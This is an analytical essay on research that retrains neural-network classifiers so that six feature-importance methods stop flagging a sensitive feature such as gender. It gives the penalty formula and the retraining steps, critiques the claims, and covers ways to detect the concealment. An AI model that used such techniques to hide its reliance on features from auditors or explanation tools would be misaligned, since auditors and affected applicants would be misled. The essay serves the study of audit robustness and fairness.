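# Training models to hide their reliance on sensitive features from explanation methods

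## What does a feature importance score measure?

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues briefly retrained small neural networks so that six popular explanation methods stopped listing a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, among the important inputs. Accuracy fell by a few percentage points. Unfairness between groups fell in some cases, rose in others, and sometimes barely changed.

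A feature is one of the inputs a model receives, and a sensitive feature is one on which decisions should not depend. A feature importance method (or attribution method) takes a trained model and one person's record, and returns a number for each feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the prediction. Dimanov and colleagues call these methods the most popular family of transparency methods in practice, and note that people commonly suggest using them to inspect models for fairness. Whether they are suitable for this depends on what the number measures, and the six methods do not all measure the same thing.

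### The auditor and the loan applicant

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The bank's network takes in her income, savings, marital status and gender and estimates her chance of repaying at 0.3, and the bank turns her down. An auditor wants to know whether her gender affected the decision. The auditor can't tell by reading the network's tens of thousands of weights, so they run a feature importance method, which ranks income highest and gender lowest, with a score near zero. The auditor concludes that the model does not use gender and is therefore fair.

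Neither claim follows from the score, but checking scores can still reveal discrimination. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give a toy example of a lender whose model puts a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. The simplest importance method returns exactly those two weights, which makes the discrimination obvious. A low score is harder to trust when the lender benefits from keeping it low. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe a lender that wants to deploy a biased model but must let regulators and customers query it, and will probably not get approval if they detect the bias.

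### Six ways to score an input

Write $f(x)$ for the model's approval score on a record $x$, and $x_i$ for the value of feature $i$. The oldest of the six methods takes the slope of the score along each feature:

$$\text{Gradient}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the slope of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel to find which pixels mattered to the score. Close to a given input, a complicated function is roughly linear, and the slopes are the weights of that linear approximation. A large slope means that a small change in the feature changes the score a lot.

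The gradient method is poorly suited to gender because it measures the effect of a very small change in a feature, and gender is a category. Dimanov and colleagues follow the standard practice of encoding categories as numbers and treating them as continuous. Suppose the bank uses $g = 0$ for women and $g = 1$ for men, and its score contains the term $0.4(3g^2 - 2g^3)$, which adds 0.4 for men and nothing for women. The term's slope, $2.4g(1-g)$, is zero at both 0 and 1, so the gradient method gives gender an importance score of zero for every applicant, even though switching an applicant's gender changes the bank's score by 0.4.

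Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain the product in *Not Just A Black Box* as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. It has the same flat-slope problem, and it also depends on how the data is coded. When the bank codes women as 0, the product for gender is zero for every woman, whatever the slope, so an auditor can infer little from that zero about the model's reliance on gender.

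*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes how the slope is calculated. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. To compute a slope, software sends a signal backwards through these units. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal wherever a unit output zero and also wherever the signal is negative. This produces cleaner pictures of what activates a unit, but the result is not a true gradient. If gender affects the approval score only through one unit that lowers the score, the backward signal is negative, so the method blocks it and gives gender an importance score of zero.

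Flat spots are the reason for integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, although the output is 1 rather than 0 because of $x$. Their method picks a baseline record $x'$, walks in a straight line from there to the actual record, and adds up the slopes on the way:

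$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In their example this gives $x$ a score of 1. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, but each score depends on which baseline record is chosen. For the loan model, if the baseline is male and differs from our applicant only in gender, the gender score shows the hidden 0.4. If the baseline is female, the gender score is zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$.

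LIME uses only the model's outputs, not its slopes, so it works on any classifier. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, LIME generates many altered copies of the record, runs the model on each, and weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ for a distance $D$ and a width $\sigma$. It then fits a simple linear model to the weighted results, and the coefficients are the importance scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method, describes the procedure for images, text and tables. On tabular data, Slack and colleagues imitate LIME's altered copies by adding random noise to every feature value, which produces applicants who could not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly nonlinear near the record, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

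SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the $n$ features are the players. Let $N$ be the full set of features, $S$ a subset of them, and $v(S)$ the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

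Suppose the model uses only two features, gender and income. The average score is 0.7. Knowing only our applicant's gender lowers it to 0.6, knowing only her income lowers it to 0.5, and knowing both lowers it to 0.3. Adding gender first lowers the score by 0.1, and adding it after income lowers it by 0.2, so gender's Shapley value is the average of the two changes, −0.15. Income's is −0.25. The two values add up to the full change of −0.4.

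A network cannot run on an incomplete record, so anyone computing Shapley values must choose what to substitute for the features treated as unknown. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) distinguishes between versions that use one fixed baseline and versions that draw baselines at random from a distribution. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, object that the usual substitutes combine values from unrelated people, so a woman's record can list her marital status as "husband". They propose a variant that uses only realistic combinations.

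The exact sum also grows exponentially with the number of features, so practitioners approximate. What Dimanov and colleagues label SHAP is expected gradients, a method from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

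Here $D$ is the data distribution and $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Variants of this are currently used in finance. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies one to banks' forecasts for stress tests and expected credit losses. The paper warns that with a broad set of baselines, the scores explain the gap to an average reference forecast rather than the gap between two particular runs.

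Five of the six methods in the 2020 study rely on the derivative of the output with respect to the feature, though guided backpropagation uses a modified version of it. The sixth, LIME, uses only the model's outputs. Agreement among the six is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent tests would be.

### What a zero does and does not imply

Under most of these methods, a feature scores zero if the model does not mathematically depend on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this rule among the axioms for path methods such as integrated gradients. Auditors need the converse, that a zero score means the model does not depend on the feature, but this can be false even when nobody has manipulated anything. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Along the straight line between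 them, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit and $x_2$ none, even though setting $x_2$ to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values split the credit equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

### Dependence, proxies and outcomes

The auditor's report ran together claims about three separate things.

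Functional dependence means that the output changes when gender alone changes. The direct test is to switch "female" to "male" in the applicant's record, leave the rest unchanged, and run the model again. Importance scores measure this dependence only indirectly, and the cubic term above shows how inaccurate they can be.

A proxy is another input from which the model can partly infer gender. Marital status is an obvious proxy if its possible entries include "husband" and "wife". If a bank deletes the gender column, the switching test will find nothing, even if the model penalises wives. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective for this reason. Frye and colleagues note that if the other features determine gender exactly, one can rewrite any model to make identical predictions on real people without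 using the gender input.

Group unfairness is a measured difference in outcomes or error rates between groups, whichever inputs caused it. Take a lender with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 36 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 4 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, so the demographic parity difference is 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and the lender approves 90% of these men and 60% of these women. Equal accuracy requires the model to be right equally often about each group, and it is right about 88% of men (54 correct approvals and 34 correct refusals per 100) and 72% of women.

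The metrics can give conflicting results. A second lender, with the same applicants, approves 50 men who would all repay and 50 women of whom 20 would default. Its demographic parity difference is zero, but its equal opportunity gap is 33 points and its accuracy gap is 40. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity, and add that it would rule out even a perfect predictor if repayment rates differed between groups. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which documents the software toolkit that Dimanov and colleagues used, offers many metrics because no single one suits every context. The 2020 study reports three more of them: equal odds (equal true positive and true negative rates), disparate impact (the ratio of approval rates, minus one) and the Theil index, an inequality measure.

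An auditor could compute the first three from a spreadsheet with columns for group, decision and repayment, without opening the model, although in practice nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Importance methods need the model and don't use repayment data, so there is no reason to expect one kind of measure to reveal the other. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with a five-person example in which the model ignores age and uses one other feature. It classifies all four mature people correctly, approving the two who deserve it, and wrongly rejects the single young person, who deserved approval. The model doesn't depend on age, so the correct importance score for age is zero, yet equal opportunity is 100% for the mature and 0% for the young. One young person is too few for a meaningful statistic, but a thousand in the same position would give the same rates.

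Conversely, using a sensitive feature can close a gap between groups. To equalise opportunity, Hardt and colleagues take an existing credit score and set a different cut-off for each group. The decision then depends explicitly on gender, and a good importance method should flag that dependence.

### Tampering with the record or with the model

Someone can falsify an explanation by altering either the input or the model. Earlier attacks altered the input, making a tiny change to one record that scrambles the importance scores but not the prediction. In lending, someone would have to doctor an applicant's file, and an auditor with the original file could undo the change. Anders and colleagues, like Dimanov and colleagues, instead alter the model. This shifts the explanations for many applicants at once, including future applicants, and the original files don't help the auditor undo it. The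 bank is best placed to make this change because it already trains the model.

Training a model with its explanations in mind does not look suspicious in itself. Erion and colleagues do it in good faith, adding a penalty during training so that, for instance, neighbouring pixels in an image get similar scores. Dimanov and colleagues also add a penalty, on the slope along the sensitive feature.

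## How was a sensitive feature hidden from six explanation methods?

Dimanov and colleagues start with a finished network and look for a small change to its weights. Write $\theta$ for the original weights, $\delta$ for the change, $g$ for a feature importance method and $j$ for the sensitive feature. The retrained model should meet two goals for every record $x$:

$$f_{\theta+\delta}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad |g(f_{\theta+\delta}, x)_j| \ll |g(f_\theta, x)_j|$$

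For the bank, this means that applicants get nearly the same scores as before, while gender's importance score drops sharply.

### The explanation loss

Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. The loss here is cross-entropy. Each person contributes $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for that person. To this loss $L$, Dimanov and colleagues add a second term, the explanation loss:

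$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\big\lVert \nabla_{X_{:,j}} L \big\rVert_1$$

$X_{:,j}$ is the data column holding the sensitive feature, with one value for each of the $n$ people. The gradient $\nabla$ lists how sharply the loss responds to a small change in each value. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. If the gradient entries for three applicants are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1, their absolute values average 0.4, so with $\alpha = 3$ the penalty adds 1.2 to the loss.

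The importance methods use the slope of the model's score, and the penalty uses the slope of the loss. Flattening the loss also flattens the score, because one person's loss is $-\log p$ and so

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right| = \frac{1}{p}\left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Since $p$ is at most 1, the slope of the loss is at least as steep as the slope of the score. The factor $1/p$ also makes the penalty heavier for people the network gets wrong. If our rejected applicant would have repaid, the network gave the correct answer a probability of 0.3, so the slope of her loss is more than three times the slope of her score.

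The whole procedure is short:

1. Set $\delta = 0$, so that the model is still the original.
2. Run all the training records through the network and compute $L$.
3. Compute the slope of the loss along the sensitive feature for each record, and average the absolute values.
4. Multiply this average by $\alpha = 3$ and add it to $L$.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the total, using Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.
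6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been 100 adjustments.

A hundred steps were enough for the retraining to settle in every run. The original training took up to 1,000 passes through the data. (Anyone reimplementing this from the earlier workshop paper should know that its algorithm multiplies by $\alpha$ twice, which would make the effective weight 9. Dimanov and colleagues corrected this in the conference version.)

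$L'$ has no term for the first goal, since it never compares the new predictions with the old ones. The retrained model resembles the original only because it starts from the original's weights, trains briefly and still has to fit the same correct answers.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had already used a very similar penalty on slopes for the opposite purpose, to stop networks from relying on features that an expert had marked as irrelevant. In one test, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey patch in a corner, and the shade of the patch revealed the digit during training. An ordinary network learned to rely on the patch and got only 55% of the test images right, because the shades there were random. Training with the penalty prevented this. But penalising a slope doesn't always stop a network from using a feature. Erion and colleagues criticise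 the method because the slope can be zero in a flat region even when the feature matters. A dishonest developer could therefore use such a penalty to hide a feature that the model still relies on.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already retrained networks to produce misleading explanations. They worked mostly with image classifiers and included the explanation itself in the penalty. In one example, an income classifier's explanations stopped highlighting race and sex while its accuracy stayed essentially the same. Their penalty uses the network's raw score for the correct class. Dimanov and colleagues use the loss instead because it also contains information about the other class. They suggest this could help the effect carry over to other explanation methods and to new people.

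### Choosing the norm and the weight

The norm determines which people the retraining concentrates on. With the three slopes above, the L1 norm pushes each slope towards zero with equal force. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, pushes nine times as hard on the slope of 0.9 as on the slope of 0.1, so small slopes tend to remain. The maximum norm pushes only on the largest slope, 0.9, so each training step responds to a single person, which makes training slow.

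Dimanov and colleagues found that all three norms reached very similar results once each had a suitable $\alpha$, though L1 converged slightly faster than the other two and gave slightly better results. L2 needed a lower $\alpha$ than L1, and the maximum norm needed one that was orders of magnitude higher.

They also varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$, with gender as the target. The explanation loss barely changed at the low end, while at the high end the network collapsed into a constant model, which gives everyone the same prediction. A constant model has a slope of zero along every feature, so it satisfies the penalty perfectly even though its predictions are useless. The workable range was about 0.1 to 10, and they used 3 throughout. Plain gradient descent, which lacks Adam's adaptive steps, was much more likely to produce a constant model.

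This failure is one reason to judge success by gender's rank among the features rather than its raw score. If retraining shrinks all the importance scores together, gender's score falls but its rank stays the same.

### The experiments

The study uses four public datasets, which *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes. Adult covers 48,842 people from 1994 US census data, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. German credit covers 1,000 bank customers, and the model sorts them into good and bad risks. Bank marketing covers 45,211 people in Portugal, and the model predicts who will sign up for a deposit. COMPAS covers 7,214 US defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend within two years.

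Dimanov and colleagues hid ten features across four datasets, one at a time: age, gender and race in Adult; age and marital status in Bank; age, race and sex in COMPAS; and age and gender in German credit. For each feature, they trained networks with 0 to 9 hidden layers of 100 units, using ten random starting points per size, which gave 1,000 networks to retrain. They discouraged large weights during the original training to keep as many weights as possible active, which gave the retraining more directions in which to change the network.

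The range of depths affects how to interpret the averages. A network with no hidden layers is logistic regression, where gender has one fixed weight. The only way to make its output less sensitive to gender at every record is to reduce that weight, which actually reduces the model's reliance on gender. Only the deeper networks can be insensitive to gender at the records but sensitive to it elsewhere.

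Dimanov and colleagues retrained the model using only the training data. They then measured the results on that data and on a test set that neither the original nor the retrained model had trained on.

### Gender's rank before and after

The most detailed results are for gender in Adult, on the training set, using models with five hidden layers. Adult has 14 inputs and ranks start at 0, so rank 13 is last. The figures are averages over the ten starting points.

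| Method | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | People with gender in top five, before | People with gender in top five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904.2 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| SHAP (expected gradients) | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |
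| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |

The last two columns give counts of people, but the mean ranks limit what the percentages can be. Under integrated gradients, gender's mean rank before retraining was 3.9. If gender had ranked 5 or lower down the list for more than 78% of people, the mean would have been higher, so gender was in the top five for at least 22% of people. After retraining, that share was at most about 0.1%.

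Gender was rarely the most important feature before the retraining. SHAP ranked it first for about 106 people, integrated gradients for 39 and LIME for one. The retraining therefore moved a moderately important feature to the bottom of the ranking, which is probably easier than hiding the feature a model relies on most.

LIME still ranked gender third or fourth for at least one person in a typical run. Such cases make up at most 0.6% of the total, so an auditor who ran LIME on 50 people chosen at random would most likely see none, though running it on everyone would reveal them.

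The effect also held for people who were not in the training data. In the Adult test set, gender again moved to the bottom of the rankings under all six methods. For the other nine features, the evidence is the explanation loss, which was almost the same on the training and test sets (0.0221 and 0.0224 for gender in German credit, for example). If the retraining had flattened the model only very close to the training records, the test loss should have been clearly higher.

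### Why LIME and SHAP changed too

The explanation loss contains only slopes at the training records, so the changes in LIME and SHAP are side effects. Dimanov and colleagues describe this as the attack transferring to other methods.

If the score barely changes with gender across the whole area that LIME's altered copies cover, LIME's linear fit will barely change with gender either. But the penalty applies only at the records, and the copies lie some distance away, so the effect on LIME should be weaker. The table fits this: after retraining, gender's mean rank number is lower under LIME than under the other five methods, and LIME has by far the most people with gender still in the top five.

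The study's version of SHAP averages slopes, so a penalty on slopes is likely to affect it. But it measures those slopes at points on straight lines between pairs of people. A line between a man and a woman passes through gender values between 0 and 1, where there are no training records. A steep rise there would have raised gender's SHAP score. Gender almost entirely disappeared from SHAP's top five, so either the flat region extended well beyond the training records or gender's effect on the output had become smaller.

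A bank could also try to fool this version of SHAP directly by including expected gradients in the penalty. Erion and colleagues found that one random baseline per record is enough for this kind of training, which adds one gradient calculation per step. Versions of SHAP that work only from the model's outputs would need a separate test.

### Was there "little change in accuracy"?

Dimanov and colleagues say their method hides a feature "with little change in accuracy". The test results below are averages over all ten depths, and each range covers the features hidden in that dataset. The second column shows how often a model would be right if it always guessed the more common answer, based on the class ratios that Le Quy and colleagues report.

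| Dataset | Accuracy of always guessing the common answer | Fall in accuracy (points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75% | 2.7–3.1 | 10–11% |
| Bank | 88% | 2.2–2.3 | 7–8% |
| COMPAS | 55% | 2.7–3.2 | 18–19% |
| German credit | 70% | 4.2–5.8 | 16–18% |

A fall of two or three points in accuracy matters more when the model was only slightly better than always guessing the same class. On Bank, a network with 90% accuracy would beat that constant guess by less than two points, so a fall of 2.2 points would leave it less accurate than the guess. The margin is larger on COMPAS. The German credit results are noisy, with a fall of 5.8 points for age and a spread of 6.6.

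The appendix of the workshop version reports that the deeper networks were more accurate after retraining than before, and suggests that the penalty might help prevent overfitting. This is hard to reconcile with the table of averages, where accuracy falls for all ten features and the spread on Adult is only about one point.

Many more predictions changed than the fall in accuracy suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With two possible answers, every changed prediction goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $m$ is the percentage of predictions that changed and $d$ is the fall in accuracy, then

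$$\text{right to wrong} = \frac{m+d}{2}, \qquad \text{wrong to right} = \frac{m-d}{2}$$

When Dimanov and colleagues hid a model's reliance on race in the COMPAS dataset, 18.4% of its test predictions changed and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Out of every 1,000 defendants, about 105 went from a correct prediction to a wrong one and 78 went from a wrong prediction to a correct one. The fall in accuracy reflects only the difference of 27, so it understates how many predictions changed.

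This much disagreement between similarly accurate models is not unusual. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) looked at models within one percentage point of the best accuracy on eight datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people got conflicting predictions from some pair of these models, and in one case switching to a single other model changed the prediction for 17%. So the changed predictions don't show that the concealment was especially disruptive. A useful comparison would be how often two ordinary networks disagree when they differ only in their random starting points.

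The retrained models fell short of the first goal of keeping predictions similar for every record. Dimanov and colleagues call the number of changed predictions small, and *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites their work as showing that one can suppress a feature's importance "without substantially changing the output of the model". That description is too generous, because the method changed the prediction for one person in ten on Adult and nearly one in five on COMPAS.

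The changes would still do little to help an auditor, who would need the original model to notice them. Heo and colleagues point out that a system's owner typically discloses neither the original model nor the training data.

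## Did the retrained model still rely on the sensitive feature?

Dimanov and colleagues say that their method can "mask a model's discriminatory use of a sensitive feature". This is true only if the retrained network still uses the feature. They acknowledge that retraining might instead have made the model ignore it, in which case its low importance scores would be correct and conceal nothing. They argue that retraining flattened the slopes but left the model otherwise much the same, and that the model still used the feature.

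Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) read the experiment differently. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, they cite it as an example of how reducing the influence of sensitive features can backfire, and they cite other papers for the deliberate masking of bias.

### The case that it did

The main argument rests on a comparison with networks that Dimanov and colleagues trained on data in which the sensitive feature had the same value for everyone. They kept the column because deleting it would have made the network smaller. Such a network can use proxies for gender but not gender itself. If retraining had taught the original network to ignore gender, the retrained and constant-feature networks should be about equally accurate. With five hidden layers, the retrained networks were clearly more accurate than the constant-feature ones and close in accuracy to the originals. Dimanov and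 colleagues infer that the retrained networks were still extracting information from the feature.

The appendix to Dimanov and colleagues' workshop version undermines this. It covers all ten depths, and in the deeper networks the original models' accuracies overlap with those of the constant-feature models, which have no access to gender. The retrained model beats both. This suggests that gender was adding little accuracy in those networks, and that the retrained model's lead probably comes from something else. Besides reduced overfitting, the hundred extra training steps might have helped, and Dimanov and colleagues do not mention giving the constant-feature models those steps.

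They also point out that the retrained models' unfairness did not match that of the constant-feature models. This is weak evidence that the retrained models still relied on the sensitive feature, because two networks of similar accuracy often make different predictions for many people even when they use the same inputs. To be stronger evidence, the mismatch would need to be larger than the usual difference between two constant-feature networks with different random starting points.

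The two versions of the paper also describe this comparison differently. In the workshop caption, which covers one five-layer network and three metrics, Dimanov and colleagues write that unfairness in equal opportunity and demographic parity was more often higher for the retrained model, and did not always behave as it did when they removed the feature. In the conference caption, which covers six metrics, they write that the retrained model was less unfair on both measures. They add that equal opportunity behaved much as it did when they removed the feature, which is mild evidence that the network had stopped using it, but in the main text they cite the same figure as evidence that it had not.

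Partial dependence plots are the most direct evidence. To draw one, set the sensitive feature to a value $v$ for all $n$ people, leave their other features alone, and average the model's outputs:

$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x^{(k)} \text{ with } s = v\big)$$

If $s$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, then $\text{PD}(1) - \text{PD}(0)$ is the average change in the model's output when people are switched from female to male. Any difference proves that the model uses $s$, although later researchers found ways to manipulate these plots too. Dimanov and colleagues report that the model "can change significantly with respect to the target attribute", but they don't say in the text how large the changes are. Because the passage is about how much retraining changed the model, the sentence may mean that the response to the feature changed, which would also be true if the network had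 stopped using it. And if a curve moves between 0 and 1 but ends where it started, that movement doesn't affect how the model treats actual men and women.

### How a flat slope can hide a real effect

The first possibility, flat slopes with continued use, is at least coherent. Take the cubic term from the loan example, whose slope, $2.4s(1-s)$, is zero for both women and men, and add it to a base score of 0.3:

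$$f(s) = 0.3 + 0.4(3s^2 - 2s^3)$$

Women score 0.3 and men score 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank rejects every woman and approves every man. Yet moving a woman's gender value from 0 to 0.01 raises her score by only about 0.0001. The score rises almost entirely between the gender values for women and men, where there are no people. The explanation loss is zero for everyone in the data, so it does not cause retraining to change this curve.

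Real networks can learn functions like this. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, studied slope penalties as a way to stop models from using irrelevant features. They trained a small network on two-dimensional data and penalised its slope along the second dimension. The resulting decision boundary was almost perfectly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so the prediction still depended on the second dimension. This dependence disappeared when they also strongly penalised large weights, which makes the whole function smoother. They also proved that, for a Gaussian process, a simpler type of model, the output must still vary with the irrelevant feature unless the function is very smooth.

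Dimanov and colleagues penalised large weights during the original training, but their formula for the retraining loss contains no such term, so their networks' outputs may have been able to curve between the records. Still, the same kind of penalty can make a network stop relying on a feature, as it did with the grey patches in the digit images.

### The difficulty with integrated gradients

Dimanov and colleagues do not discuss an awkward consequence of their own results, which follows from the formula for integrated gradients. That method adds up the slopes along a path, including the stretch between 0 and 1. For the curve above, with a woman as the baseline and a man as the record, it gives

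$$\int_0^1 2.4\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.4$$

If the retrained networks still had a steep rise between the two gender values, integrated gradients should have exposed it, because it captures the full effect of gender. But gender fell to near the bottom of that method's ranking too, and it remained among the top five features for almost nobody. The choice of baseline can't explain this, because a baseline that hides the effect for one sex reveals it for the other.

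With more than one feature, there is a way out, because contributions can cancel. Let $m$ be 1 for married people and 0 for unmarried people, and let the score be

$$f(s,m) = 0.5 + 0.8(3s^2 - 2s^3)(m - 0.5)$$

A married man scores 0.9, an unmarried man 0.1, and any woman 0.5. The slope along gender is again zero for every real person. With an unmarried woman as the baseline, integrated gradients explains the married man's score by adding up the slopes along the path from her to him. The slope along gender is negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, and the halves cancel exactly, so gender gets an attribution of 0 and marital status gets 0.4. Yet switching only the man's gender would lower his score from 0.9 to 0.5.

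The cancellation depends on the baseline, though. With a married woman as the baseline, the full 0.4 is attributed to gender. Expected gradients, the study's version of SHAP, averages over many baselines and attributes 0.1 to gender if the four combinations are equally common. To keep gender out of the top five under integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, a network would need cancellations that work for thousands of people along many paths, and the penalty does nothing to encourage them. It seems more likely that gender's real effect on the output shrank in most of these networks.

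The retrained model probably still relied on the sensitive feature to some extent. The explanation loss for gender in Adult averaged 0.11 on the test set. If the network codes gender as 0 and 1 and the slope stays constant in between, switching a person's gender changes their loss by 0.11, enough to move a probability of 0.50 to about 0.45. If the reported figure already includes the weight of 3, as the workshop version's algorithm implies, the probability moves by only about two percentage points. This estimate is rough, but a change of this size would alter the decision for someone close to the cut-off, even with gender ranked last.

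### Unfairness is a different question

The model in the 2020 paper's five-person example ignores age, so the example is not evidence of hidden use, even though the model wrongly rejects the only young person. The approval rates are 0/1 for the young and 2/4 for the mature, a demographic parity difference of 50 points. Adding $k$ deserving mature people next to the two approved ones raises the mature approval rate to $(2+k)/(4+k)$, which is 90% for $k = 16$ and approaches 100% as $k$ grows.

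A model can be arbitrarily unfair without any functional dependence on age. In that case, the zero score for age is correct, so nothing is hidden. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2020), Dimanov describes the attack as using fairness "as a proxy measure for the fidelity of an explanation method". His own example shows why that proxy fails, since a perfectly faithful explanation can accompany a very unfair model.

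The measured changes in unfairness also can't show whether the retrained model still relied on the sensitive feature. Averaged over the hundred networks for each feature, Dimanov and colleagues found that unfairness rose for some features, fell for others and stayed about the same for the rest. Disparate impact varied most, and the six metrics mostly moved together. These averages use signed differences, which are hard to interpret. For example, if women's approval rate goes from 20 points below men's to 5 points below, the signed change is +15 points even though the gap has narrowed.

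The workshop appendix also compares absolute unfairness, which avoids this problem, but its account is confusing. Dimanov and colleagues write that retraining consistently made the shallower networks, with up to five hidden layers, more unfair, but in the caption of the matching plot they report no consistent pattern. The plot shows retrained minus original unfairness, so negative values mean less unfairness, and its axis runs from −0.35 to only 0.05. The researchers report mixed results for the deeper networks.

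One would expect mixed results whether or not the networks still used the feature. For example, Wang and colleagues recently trained BERT, a language model, to detect hate speech, and measured how much its predictions changed when they swapped the words for one racial group with those for another. Training on extra examples with such words swapped made the model depend much less on them, cutting the average change from 3.17 points to 0.50. But the model became less fair as measured by the gap in false positive rates between the groups, which rose from 0.50 points to 5.88.

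### Two variants from Faculty

Researchers at Faculty, a company in London, ran two close variants of the experiment on the Adult data in 2020. Both teams replaced the slope penalty with one on the effect of switching sex:

$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|f(x^{(k)} \text{ with } s=1) - f(x^{(k)} \text{ with } s=0)\big|$$

They changed the penalty because sex is a category, so its slope means little. The cubic curve above has no slope penalty, but its penalty under the new measure is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ per person. A network can avoid the new penalty only by reducing its dependence on sex. Neither experiment is therefore an exact replication, and neither can show whether the slope penalty leaves hidden dependence. The experiments can show how a network behaves once it has actually stopped using the feature.

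In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues retrained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, using 200 batches and $\alpha = 3$. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for over 98% of people in the test set, with the same accuracy. They conclude that its predictions no longer depended directly on sex. The demographic parity difference fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the model had switched to using marital status and relationship (the entry that records whether someone is a husband or a wife).

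This considerably weakens the accuracy argument for the 2020 models. A network can lose all direct dependence on sex and stay just as accurate, so high accuracy after retraining is poor evidence that a model still uses the sensitive feature.

Begley and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the switch. Ordinary Shapley values divide up a model's output. Theirs divide up its unfairness. Let $a$ be 0 or 1 for a person's group and $p(a)$ that group's share of the population, and define

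$$g_a(x) = f(x)\,\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

The sign depends on the person's true group, even when the calculation substitutes another value for sex in the record. Shapley values always add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none. Averaged over the population, $g$ with all features known is the mean score of group 0 minus the mean score of group 1. With no features known, both groups get the same average score and the two terms cancel. So the values, $\Phi_i$ for feature $i$, satisfy a sum rule:

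$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=1]$$

The right-hand side is the demographic parity difference, calculated with scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Retraining brought the value for sex to zero, but the values for marital status and relationship rose. A bank can move unfairness from one feature to another, but it can't lower the total without narrowing the gap in average scores. The total provides the protection, and an auditor who knows everyone's group can compute it from the scores alone. The individual values add information about which features contribute to the gap.

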